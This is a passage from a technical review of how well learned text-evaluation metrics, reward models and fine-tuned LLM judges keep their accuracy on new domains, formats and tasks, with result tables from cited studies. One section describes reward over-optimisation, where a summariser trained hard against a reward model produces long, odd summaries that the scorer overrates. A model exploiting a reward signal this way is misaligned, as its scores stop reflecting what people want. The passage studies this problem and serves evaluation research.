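| OpenAI, Reddit | overall quality | 0.73 | 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
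| OpenAI, Reddit | coherence | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

On overall quality, COMET did better than COMES on both news and Reddit summaries, although only COMES had been trained on summaries. COMES's coherence output did worst, and even on coherence, its relevance output agreed with people better. The news summaries in these tests come from CNN/DailyMail, like those in SummEval, so the task and subject were the same, but the systems, raters and rating instructions were different.

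Training on translation first raised the coherence output's correlation with overall quality on Reddit from −0.06 to 0.68. However, it lowered the same correlation for the relevance output on news from 0.77 to 0.38, so it doesn't reliably help. The Reddit correlations also appear to cover only 12 systems.

In a 2023 talk, Krubiński and Pecina called it "inconsistent" to train a scorer on one rated dataset and apply it to others, and recommended the reference-free COMET for summaries. That advice suits English news better than other material. On Reddit data, ordinary COMET matched human ratings of overall quality more closely than the reference-free version did. On individual summaries in five other languages, ordinary COMET's correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.82, against −0.03 to 0.31 for the reference-free version, though each language had only 270 summaries from two systems.

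### COMET on summaries in more languages

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, ran a larger test in eight languages. They had GPT-3.5 and Gemini summarise news articles, damaged a third of the summaries, and collected ratings of coherence and completeness. They left the article out of COMET's input, so COMET compared each summary only with the reference.

COMET had the highest Pearson correlation with people's ratings of any neural metric in three of four comparisons. For coherence, its correlation was 0.32 in languages with plenty of training text and 0.18 in the others. Its correlations for completeness were 0.13 and 0.24, respectively. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the ratings. COMET wasn't the best choice for every language. On coherence in Chinese and Yoruba, for example, its correlation was 0.07, while ROUGE-1's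 was 0.20.

Other metrics seem to outperform COMET even on translation, the task it was built for. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics on both tasks in six Indian languages. Among the metrics trained on human ratings, COMET agreed best with people on summaries and BLEURT on translations, although both learned from ratings of translations. Prompted language models agreed with people better than either.

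### Moving from news to medicine

To isolate the effect of subject matter, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested translation metrics on medical translations in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. Tests on summaries can't isolate this effect because they change the task. WMT's organisers had described fine-tuned metrics as robust across domains, but their competitions often reuse the same domains, such as news, from year to year. So a metric may look robust because its tests resemble its training data.

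Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 MQM judgements of medical abstracts translated by 21 systems across 11 language pairs. The annotators had experience with medical translation. The original references came from published abstracts, whose authors may not be native speakers, so professional translators wrote new ones. Other linguists then checked these for errors.

Raw correlations from the two subjects aren't directly comparable, partly because 72% of segments in the medical set contained no error, against 45% in the general WMT set. Zouhar and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline within each domain. It is the average Kendall correlation of three surface metrics: BLEU, chrF (which compares sequences of characters) and TER (which counts the edits needed to reach the reference):

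margin = τ(metric) − average τ(BLEU, chrF, TER).

On the general texts, one version of COMET has a correlation of 0.309, a margin of 0.167 over the baseline of 0.142. On the medical texts, its correlation is 0.284 and the baseline is 0.168, so the margin shrinks to 0.116. The table gives single-segment results for some of the metrics, with margins calculated the same way. PRISM is a likelihood scorer like BARTScore, and GEMBA prompts a GPT model for a grade.

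| Metric | Tuned on ratings? | General, τ | Medical, τ | General, margin | Medical, margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | no | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| PRISM, with reference | no | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| GEMBA | no (prompted) | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |
| COMET 2021, direct assessments | yes | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET 2021, MQM | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
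| COMET 2021, reference-free | yes | 0.294 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.037 |
| BLEURT | yes | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |

The metrics tuned on ratings lost much of their lead, while BERTScore and PRISM roughly kept theirs. GEMBA's margin disappeared too, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what its underlying model was trained on. COMET still had the highest correlation on medical text (0.284), so switching to BLEU because of this study would give a developer worse results.

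The size of the drop depends on which surface metric is the baseline. Zouhar and colleagues assume that surface metrics behave the same in every domain, but from general to medical text, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213 while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. With TER alone as the baseline, the margin of the direct-assessment COMET would grow from 0.169 to 0.184. The correlations of all seven rating-tuned metrics fell on medical text, while those of BERTScore and both versions of PRISM rose, which is better evidence than the change in margin. However, the general test data cover only three language pairs, so subject matter isn't the only difference between the two sets.

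Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier domain studies in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* for varying the systems, annotators or test conditions along with the subject. To separate these effects, they collected 18,800 error annotations from several annotators. According to Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) in *LocQE*, the metrics were still biased on unfamiliar subjects in this controlled test. The test also showed that human annotators err independently, whereas metrics tend to share errors. Averaging several metrics' scores would therefore help less than averaging several people's scores.

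### Forgotten, or never learned?

A scorer can fail on medical text for two reasons. Its base model may have learned enough about medical language to judge it, then lost this knowledge during training on news, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Or the scorer may never have learned to grade medical translations well. A developer could stop training earlier to address the first problem, but the second requires different data.

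Zouhar and colleagues tested this by retraining COMET with zero, one, two, four or eight passes over the direct assessments, followed by zero to eight passes over the MQM scores. All the ratings came from general WMT data. With forgetting, agreement on medical text should rise at first and then drop sharply as training continues. These are some of the Kendall correlations:

| Training | General text | Medical text |
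| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.118 | 0.071 |
| One pass over direct assessments | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| Then one pass over MQM scores | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Then eight passes over MQM scores, instead of one | 0.323 | 0.270 |

COMET was weaker on medical text at every stage, with no sharp drop, which suggests that it had never learned the missing skill. The first pass over general ratings still raised its correlation on medical text from 0.071 to 0.282. Part of that rise is trivial, because an untrained COMET's scoring network has arbitrary parameters. But most of what COMET learned about grading medical translations evidently came from ratings of other subjects.

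The released models fit this explanation less well. The MQM version does better than the direct-assessment version on general text but worse on medical text (0.249 against 0.284), which looks like some forgetting. However, the two may differ in more than their last stage of training.

Adding 1,000 medical judgements to the training data raised COMET's correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, averaged over eight runs. Adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first 1,000 helped more than the next 5,000. These gains show that COMET's design can handle medical text. When Zouhar and colleagues instead trained the base model further on medical text, BERTScore improved but COMET didn't, although both use XLM-RoBERTa. COMET apparently lacked examples of how people grade medical translations, rather than exposure to medical vocabulary.

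A scorer trained on human ratings also learns which scores are typical. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), Zouhar, Chen and colleagues put the year of the competition in front of each training translation. Average human scores had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. When they changed only the year label on the same test translations, COMET's average score was 0.737 with 2019 and 0.749 with 2021. A text's subject could have the same effect if translations on that subject are usually good or usually bad.

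### Software, slang and memes

Later tests show similar problems on text less like news. Hämmerl and colleagues studied localisation, the adaptation of products for another country, which includes translating menus, help pages and technical documents. They tested COMETKiwi, a reference-free COMET model, on machine translations paired with versions corrected by human editors. On a company's own data, it picked the corrected version only slightly more often than chance, although it did much better on WMT data. Some of the editors' changes are matters of taste, so no scorer could be expected to pick the corrected version every time.

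The researchers then used the corrections as training data. Training on 10,000 to 20,000 examples, less than 1% of the size of COMETKiwi's original training data, raised accuracy by 6.1 to 13.8 percentage points. Training only on pairs made the model better at choosing between two translations, but worse at giving scores that matched translators' ratings across different texts. Mixing pairs with artificial scores improved both.

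Some errors needed a more specific fix. COMETKiwi gave identical scores to French sentences with and without the required non-breaking space, because its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) discarded the difference. On a test set of such details, including long numbers, it scored the correct version higher in 45% of in-house pairs and 30% of public ones. Modifying the tokeniser and adding 5,000 training pairs with these errors raised those figures to 90% and 86%, but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs.

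Other teams have also found that a little in-domain data helps. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (2025) reports that a COMET model tuned on in-house ratings agreed better with human ratings in the team's own subject areas than the released model did. *COMET-poly* (2025) proposes giving the scorer similar translations and their human scores as extra input instead of retraining it.

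Scorers trained on translation can mislead when a good translation has to depart from its source. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared several ways of translating Russian internet memes into English. On the meme passages, three reference-free neural metrics tended to rank unaided machine translation among the best methods and translation guided by an analysis of the meme among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. The metrics gave higher scores to wording that stayed close to the source. This tendency may have helped the reference-free COMET on SummEval's consistency ratings, but it was a disadvantage here.

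Informal writing also causes trouble for these scorers. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) found that xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks errors, disagreed with a language-model judge on 21–50% of cases from conversations and social media, compared with around 10% for more formal text. It tended to give lower scores to better but more casual translations, though this may be partly because the references were rather formal. Results can also depend on the direction of translation, even for the same kind of text. On social-media posts in *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026), BLEURT's segment-level Pearson correlation was higher than BLEU's for Chinese-to-English translation (0.47 against 0.33) but lower for English-to-Chinese (0.34 against 0.45).

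These scorers usually detect severe errors. In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), every metric scored the original translation higher than an unrelated one or the same words in random order. But the metrics were poor at detecting wrong tenses, wrong titles and ancient words translated in their modern sense.

Prompted language models now outperform COMET on WMT's tests. In 2025, WMT's organisers found that large language models were strong at ranking systems, while older reference-based metrics did better on single segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026) then reported that all the language-model evaluators clearly beat COMET and xCOMET on the WMT26 data. But they can still fail on unfamiliar text. On the localisation pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the editor's version even less often than COMETKiwi did, and in the meme study a language model that judged whole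 texts had almost no agreement with the human evaluator.

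## Do fine-tuned language-model judges and reward models keep their accuracy on new material?

COMET learned from people's ratings of single translations. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two texts. Developers then use it to train a text generator, which learns to write text that scores highly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model only on comparisons of summaries, so it is a summarisation-tuned scorer. Fine-tuned LLM judges mostly learn from answers to general questions, so they are evidence of how narrow training affects a judge on other material, but not of the effect of training on summaries.

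### A reward model for Reddit summaries

The training texts were Reddit posts with short summaries, some by the posters themselves and some by models. Hired raters made about 65,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same post. The reward model started as a GPT-style model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write such summaries. They added a layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₀,

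loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

averaged over all comparisons. The function σ turns the difference in reward into a probability that people prefer y₁. Suppose the preferred summary gets 1.5 and the other 0.5 (invented numbers). The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the rewards the other way round, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

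Only the difference between two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Stiennon and colleagues chose the zero point by setting the average reward of the posters' own summaries to zero. A reward of 2 for a hotel description would mean little without another description to compare it with.

### From Reddit to news

The researchers then had the reward model compare summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, without further training. The table shows how often each scorer picked the same summary as a rater. In both columns, the two summaries in a pair came from the same model.

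| Scorer | Reddit | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 67.5% | 64.8% |
| Another rater | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Always picking the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 55.2% |
| Probability under a 6.7-billion summary writer | 54.3% | 47.6% |

(The text of the paper gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model on news. This looks like a slip, since the full table has 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length.)

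The larger model lost about three points on news, but the raters also agreed with each other less often there. The model still agreed with a rater about as often as a second rater did. The last row is the closest to an untuned baseline, because it scores summaries by their likelihood under a summary-writing model, much as BARTScore does. That scorer did slightly worse than chance on news. Training on Reddit comparisons evidently helped the reward model judge news summaries in a way that training to write summaries had not.

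This is less impressive when compared with the rule "pick the longer summary". The larger reward model beat that rule by 13 points on Reddit but by only four on news, where it picked the longer summary in 64.7% of pairs. Some of its success on news may therefore come from favouring length, which happened to suit these raters. But longer summaries also tend to cover more, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model relies on length itself. If it does, it would be less accurate on tasks where people want short answers.

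Gleave and Irving (2022) repeated the experiment in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using the same human comparisons and smaller base models from DeepMind. Their largest model, with about 1.3 billion parameters, agreed with raters 64.8% of the time on Reddit and 65.9% on news. Agreement was 61.8% and 61.4% for a model with 417 million parameters, and 60.7% and 58.7% for one with 117 million. The margins of error are between two and five points, so none of the three models shows a clear drop from Reddit to news.

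They also tested calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Because σ gives a probability for every comparison, they sorted the comparisons into ten groups by confidence and checked the accuracy in each. A well-calibrated model should be right in about 80% of the comparisons where its confidence is 80%. The models came close to this on both Reddit and news, and closer with more parameters and more training data. This is a better result than Dai and colleagues found for the consistency checker WeCheck, whose scores shifted from one kind of text to another.

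A developer can't tell from good average calibration which comparisons a model has misjudged for lack of knowledge. Gleave and Irving tried to find these by training up to 42 reward models and measuring how much they disagreed. They measured error against a reward model trained on all the human comparisons. Disagreement had a Spearman correlation of at most 0.36 with this error, so it explained at most about 13% of the variation. They suspect the models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained model.

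All of this is domain shift within summarisation. The subject changes from personal posts to news, but the task is still to pick the better of two summaries. Neither paper tests its reward models on dialogue, translation or data descriptions. Stiennon and colleagues suggest using their method for dialogue and translation, but that would require collecting new comparisons for each task. Gleave and Irving describe summarisation as a narrow task compared with open-ended dialogue.

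### What the reward model notices

A set of deliberately altered summaries gives a better idea of what the model had learned. These tests all used Reddit posts. In one of them, people made small edits to improve a summary. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 83.7% of cases, and other people preferred it in 85.6%. The gap came entirely from edits that shortened the summary:

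| Edit | Larger reward model chose the improved version | People chose the improved version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |

The model scored the original summary higher than a version with two people's roles swapped in 97.4% of cases. It scored the first three sentences of a post higher in the right order than in a random order 75.5% of the time. Most of the summary metrics that Sai and colleagues tested couldn't detect reordered sentences at all.

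The reward models did less well on some crude changes to summaries. When the summary was just the post's title, the larger model scored it above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. Another test used a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of each summary, which made it wrong. The smaller model scored the correct summary higher only 34.3% of the time, and the larger one 74.5%. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned that good summaries end this way, a shortcut that fails even within Reddit.

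### Training a generator against the scorer

A test set contains texts written or generated without regard to the scorer. When a developer uses the scorer as a training target, training pushes the generator toward texts with high rewards, which will include texts that the scorer overrates as well as good ones.

Stiennon and colleagues limited this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

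Here π is the probability that the generator in training assigns to the summary, and π₀ is the probability that the starting generator assigns to it. If training has made a summary 100 times as probable and β is 0.05 (invented numbers), the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

The researchers trained several generators against an early version of the reward model, each with a different β, and had raters compare the generated summaries with the posters' own. Mild optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters preferred the generated summaries less often. Eventually, the model's scores correlated negatively with the raters' preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries were long, poor and full of odd phrasing, although they still gave the rough gist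 of the post.

The choice of scorer affected how soon this happened. In a separate test, the researchers used a simpler way of optimising, generating many summaries per post and keeping the highest-scoring one. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they scored the summaries with ROUGE than when they used the reward models.

The benefits of moderate optimisation could even carry over to news. Raters gave news summaries from the larger generator optimised on Reddit an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for a generator of the same size that had only imitated Reddit summaries. The optimised summaries were longer (175 characters against 127), which explains some of the difference.

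Optimisation also makes summaries harder to compare. On pairs of summaries from the optimised generator, the larger reward model agreed with raters 62.3% of the time and ROUGE 49.9%. Raters agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time on these pairs, so the reward model's lower agreement here doesn't show that it had become worse than a person. Under heavy optimisation, however, its scores began to run counter to human preference, even though neither the task nor the subject had changed. A scorer tuned on summaries could therefore agree well with people on a fixed set of chatbot replies and still be a bad target for training a chatbot.

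### Judges tested on each other's formats

Fine-tuned LLM judges face the additional problem of format shift. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, took four published judges and ran each on the test sets of all four:

- JudgeLM reads two answers together and gives each a score. It learned from GPT-4's judgements.
- PandaLM reads two answers and names the better one. It learned from GPT-3.5's judgements.
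- Auto-J can compare two answers or grade one.
- Prometheus grades one answer at a time against a stated criterion. It learned from GPT-4's grades.

The first three result columns give the percentage of correct verdicts on pairs. The last gives the Pearson correlation with grades for single answers.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
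| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, 13B, choosing directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, 13B, grading each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus, which was trained to grade one answer at a time, failed almost completely when it had to choose between two. On JudgeLM's test, where a verdict can be "first", "second" or "tie", it did worse than random guessing. But when Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its accuracy more than doubled on JudgeLM's test and nearly tripled on Auto-J's. On Auto-J's test it overtook JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained on pairs of answers. Much of the failure therefore came from the question format,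 and a developer can avoid that part by using the format the judge was trained on.

The judges did much better on new answers in a familiar format. Auto-J scored higher than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. However, GPT-4 supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so scores on those tests measure agreement with GPT-4, and only scores on the PandaLM and Auto-J tests measure agreement with people.

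Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on conversations with several turns (MT-Bench) and on detecting made-up facts (HaluEval). All figures are percentages of correct verdicts. The dialogue column shows results for the 13-billion-parameter version of Prometheus, and the other columns show results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Judge | Multi-turn dialogue | Made-up facts in answers | Made-up facts in summaries | Made-up facts in dialogue |
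| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM | 48.7 | – | – | – |
| PandaLM | 55.2 | – | – | – |
| Auto-J | 51.7 | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Prometheus | 53.2 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 | 66.9 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

All four judges were trained on single questions and answers, and each scored at least 11 points below GPT-4 on conversations. Auto-J and Prometheus were also poor at detecting made-up facts. Changing the prompt to ask specifically about facts made no real difference. On summaries, for instance, Auto-J scored 53.1% with the specific prompt and 53.5% with its usual one. The judges presumably gave a general verdict regardless of the prompt.

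### Did tuning do the damage?

Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task and removes its general abilities. Some of their evidence supports this. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output format even when the prompt told them to explain their reasoning first. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%.

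They also trained three new judges on the same data. One generated its verdict as text, another used a simple classification layer, and the third was about 20 times smaller. On Prometheus's test, the three judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. However, models trained on the same labels should give similar answers whether or not they have lost other abilities.

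More importantly, these tests don't include the untuned base models. The four judges did worse than GPT-4, but GPT-4 is far stronger than any of their base models, so the gap doesn't show that tuning harmed them. A base model with 7 or 13 billion parameters may have been just as bad at judging conversations, or worse.

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) does report results for an untuned base model. Vicuna-13B, the chat model from which the 13-billion-parameter JudgeLM was tuned, failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the test questions, while the tuned judges always produced one. On PandaLM's human-labelled test, which wasn't in JudgeLM's training data, the three sizes of JudgeLM agreed with people 65.1%, 69.0% and 75.2% of the time, compared with 59.3% for PandaLM. Huang and colleagues found PandaLM slightly ahead of the smallest JudgeLM on the same test, so a difference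 of a few points between judges is weak evidence that one is better.

Zhu and colleagues also isolated a smaller change in format, which was whether the judge sees a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion judge on 3,500 examples in three ways and measured its agreement with GPT-4:

| Training examples | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
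| With references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| A mixture | 76.9% | 80.4% |

Adding references lowered the accuracy of the judge trained without them, even though a reference should make judging easier. It also made that judge more biased towards whichever answer came first. Removing references did almost no harm, since the judge trained with them did as well without them as the judge trained without them. Training on both kinds of example removed the problem. This suggests that format shift is one of the easier kinds of shift to fix, provided the developer can retrain the judge.

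A judge's confidence can also help identify which verdicts to trust. Huang and colleagues estimated confidence from how concentrated the judge's word probabilities were, compared with those of its base model. They kept the most confident half of JudgeLM's verdicts and had GPT-4 judge the rest. Averaged over four test sets, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached alone. Confidence was useful even on Auto-J's test, where JudgeLM was weak. Agreement there was 56% for the confident half of its verdicts, against 43% for a random half.

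### New questions and newer answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned judges with untuned models, which the cross-format tests do not. Each judge sees two answers to a question, one correct and one incorrect, both written by the same model, and has to pick the correct one. The questions come from a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems and from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The judge sees each pair in both orders and is scored as right only if it picks the correct answer both times, so guessing would give 25%.

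They trained three base models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate GPT-4o explanations that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a good and a bad judgement of the same pair and makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one. The third method combines SFT and DPO.

They then tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training data ("seen" questions) and on new answers to questions it had never had. These are the results for maths, with judges trained and tested on answers from stronger models:

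| Base model | Training | Untuned, new questions | Tuned, seen questions | Tuned, new questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 27.8% | 46.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 27.8% | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both | 27.8% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 29.1% | 43.3% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 29.1% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B | both | 29.1% | 67.3% | 60.9% |
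| Mistral-24B | SFT | 38.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 38.0% | 79.1% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B | both | 38.0% | 81.3% | 71.1% |

Eight of the nine fine-tuned judges did worse on new questions, and the best judge lost the most, at 10 points. The untuned models did about equally well on both sets, so the new questions weren't harder. The judges must have memorised something about the training questions, perhaps their answers.

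Singh and colleagues conclude that their judges struggle to generalise to new questions, but a comparison with the untuned models is more favourable. On average, tuning raised accuracy on new questions by 23 points, and the tuned judges were five points less accurate on new questions than on seen ones. Even the judge with the largest drop was 33 points more accurate than its base model. Results on MMLU-Pro follow the same pattern with smaller drops, such as 4.5 points for the best judge. A test that reuses training questions will overstate a judge's accuracy, but nothing here suggests that tuning made any judge worse. The new questions came from the same collections as the old ones, so this is a much milder change than a new task.

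The same study tests whether a judge trained on answers from older, weaker models can grade those of newer, stronger ones. Accuracy on new questions fell in every case. For example, the 24-billion-parameter judge with combined training got 71.4% right on the weak models' answers and 65.2% on the strong models'. But the untuned models were also less accurate on the strong models' answers, and for Ministral-8B the untuned model's drop (4.7 points) was larger than any tuned version's.

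Comparing the older judges with retrained ones gives a fairer measure of what the older judges lacked. Judges trained on strong models' answers were better at judging such answers than judges trained on weak models' answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. They also came within about three points of the older judges on weak models' answers. This suggests that summary scorers, whose training data often come from systems of 2020 or earlier, lose some accuracy on current text even if the task stays the same.

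### A large judge that got worse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026). They fine-tuned judges on 100,000 graded answers to general instructions, in English, Spanish and Basque. GPT models had produced both the answers and the grades, which run from 1 to 5. The in-domain test was RECON, for which GPT-4o wrote answers to match each of the five grades, much as in the training data. The out-of-domain test was FLASK, which has human grades for ordinary model outputs.

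Changing only the language did little harm. Fine-tuning 8-billion-parameter judges only on English data still raised their average Pearson correlation on RECON from 0.468 to 0.663 in Spanish and from 0.567 to 0.636 in Basque, though judges trained on data in those languages did even better.

The move to FLASK affected small and large models differently. This table compares two sizes of Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, before and after tuning on all three languages. Lower squared error is better.

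| Model and language | RECON, Pearson | FLASK, Pearson | FLASK, squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, English | 0.526 → 0.841 | 0.301 → 0.393 | 3.16 → 3.84 |
| 8B, Spanish | 0.501 → 0.723 | 0.193 → 0.258 | 2.94 → 4.18 |
| 8B, Basque | 0.460 → 0.735 | 0.213 → 0.308 | 3.35 → 3.04 |
| 70B, English | 0.803 → 0.900 | 0.594 → 0.440 | 1.48 → 3.02 |
| 70B, Spanish | 0.705 → 0.856 | 0.476 → 0.350 | 1.66 → 2.68 |
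| 70B, Basque | 0.750 → 0.831 | 0.424 → 0.336 | 2.50 → 2.08 |

Tuning improved both models on RECON, where the large model rose from 0.803 to 0.900 in English. On FLASK, tuning raised the small model's correlation in all three languages but lowered the large model's in all three. Testing the large model only on RECON would have missed this decline.

Tuning can improve a model's correlation with human grades while increasing its error, or the reverse. After tuning, the small model ranked FLASK answers better, but its grades in English and Spanish were further from the human ones. In Basque, the large model's grades moved closer to the human ones, but its ranking got worse. So whether tuning helps can depend on whether a developer needs a ranking or a grade.

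Zubiaga and colleagues found that the large model tended to grade lower than people did before tuning, then gave more 5s after each of the three passes over the training data. Giving a 5 to answers that people would grade 3, 4 and 5 lowers the correlation with human grades because the model no longer ranks those answers. This may happen because many of the bad answers in the training data were made bad on purpose, so an answer with an ordinary mistake looks excellent by comparison. UniEval's artificially damaged summaries could have a similar effect on a summary scorer.

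The researchers suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to judge well, so any instruction helped, while the large model already judged well and mostly picked up a tendency to give high grades. Tuning therefore made the large model worse, whereas with BART, PEGASUS and T5, existing skill only reduced the gain from tuning.

The size and cause of that loss are uncertain. The out-of-domain comparison covers only one model with 70 billion parameters. Another table in the same paper gives the model's untuned correlation on English FLASK as 0.524 instead of 0.594, which would roughly halve the drop. The move from RECON to FLASK also replaces GPT's grades with human ones and made-to-order answers with real ones, so the change in subject matter may explain little of the loss.

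Even after the drop, the large tuned judge agreed with people more than the small tuned one did (0.440 against 0.393 in English). But untuned models did better than both, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama reaching 0.531 and GPT-5.2 reaching 0.684. Tuning slightly improved the large model's agreement with people on conciseness, readability and insight, but agreement fell on logical correctness, factual accuracy and harmlessness.

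## Does training on many tasks give a scorer that works on new ones?

The judges in the last section were trained on one kind of material, and several did badly when the format or the kind of answer changed. One proposed remedy is to train a single scorer on many tasks and qualities. The prompt defines the quality to grade, so a user can add a new one by writing its definition. To test such a scorer, researchers leave a whole task out of its training and check how well its ratings on that task agree with people's.

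The held-out task is excluded from the fine-tuning data, but it isn't entirely new to the model, because the base model was already trained on many kinds of text. The most useful baseline is therefore the same model before fine-tuning.

### X-Eval

Liu and colleagues built X-Eval from a FLAN-T5 model with 780 million parameters. They collected human ratings for 27 qualities of summaries, dialogue and data descriptions, counting coherence in a summary and coherence in a dialogue as two qualities. They trained X-Eval on 14 of these qualities and kept the other 13 for testing. The training included no data descriptions.

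X-Eval was trained on four kinds of exercise made from the ratings: grading a text, choosing the better of two, ranking three, and answering a yes/no question. In a second training stage, the input also included verdicts on other qualities, such as "This sentence is consistent with the source." When X-Eval grades a new text, it first judges the text on the quality whose definition is most similar to that of the requested quality, and adds that verdict to the input. It then calculates its score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as UniEval does.

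All figures are average Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Test | What is new to X-Eval | Untuned FLAN-T5 | X-Eval | UniEval | BARTScore | GPT-4 (G-Eval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval | texts | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.474 | 0.385 | 0.514 |
| Topical-Chat | texts | 0.214 | 0.605 | 0.577 | – | 0.588 |
| FED, single replies | qualities | 0.247 | 0.398 | 0.215 | 0.128 | 0.455 |
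| FED, whole conversations | qualities | 0.395 | 0.485 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.573 |
| SFRES and SFHOT | task | 0.225 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.263 | 0.269 |

(Liu and colleagues list lower UniEval figures for the first two tests, 0.443 and 0.535, apparently from versions trained on all qualities at once. The table has the results of the stronger, sequentially trained versions.)

Tuning helped on every test, but it helped less on tests that differed more from the training data. The gain was 0.24 on SummEval and 0.39 on Topical-Chat, where the scorer judged qualities it had been trained on. It fell to 0.15 and 0.09 on FED's new qualities, and to 0.08 on the new task, hotel and restaurant descriptions. The smaller gain on the new task may be partly due to the data, since raters called most of the descriptions good.

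On data descriptions, the summary version of UniEval is a useful comparison for X-Eval because it is about the same size and its final training used only summaries. X-Eval beat it by just 0.021 on average. The advantage came entirely from informativeness (0.288 against 0.237), while UniEval was slightly ahead on naturalness (0.327 against 0.319). Liu and colleagues also trained a version of X-Eval on yes/no questions alone, without definitions, which is close to UniEval's method. That version reached 0.283, almost exactly UniEval's result. On this task, ratings from more tasks seem to have helped little until the definitions and the other kinds of exercise were added.

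Broad training made much more difference on FED, where UniEval did worse than untuned FLAN-T5. But X-Eval had trained on other dialogue datasets, so only the qualities being scored were new. Tuning still lowered agreement on one of them, flexibility, from 0.424 to 0.324.

### InstructScore

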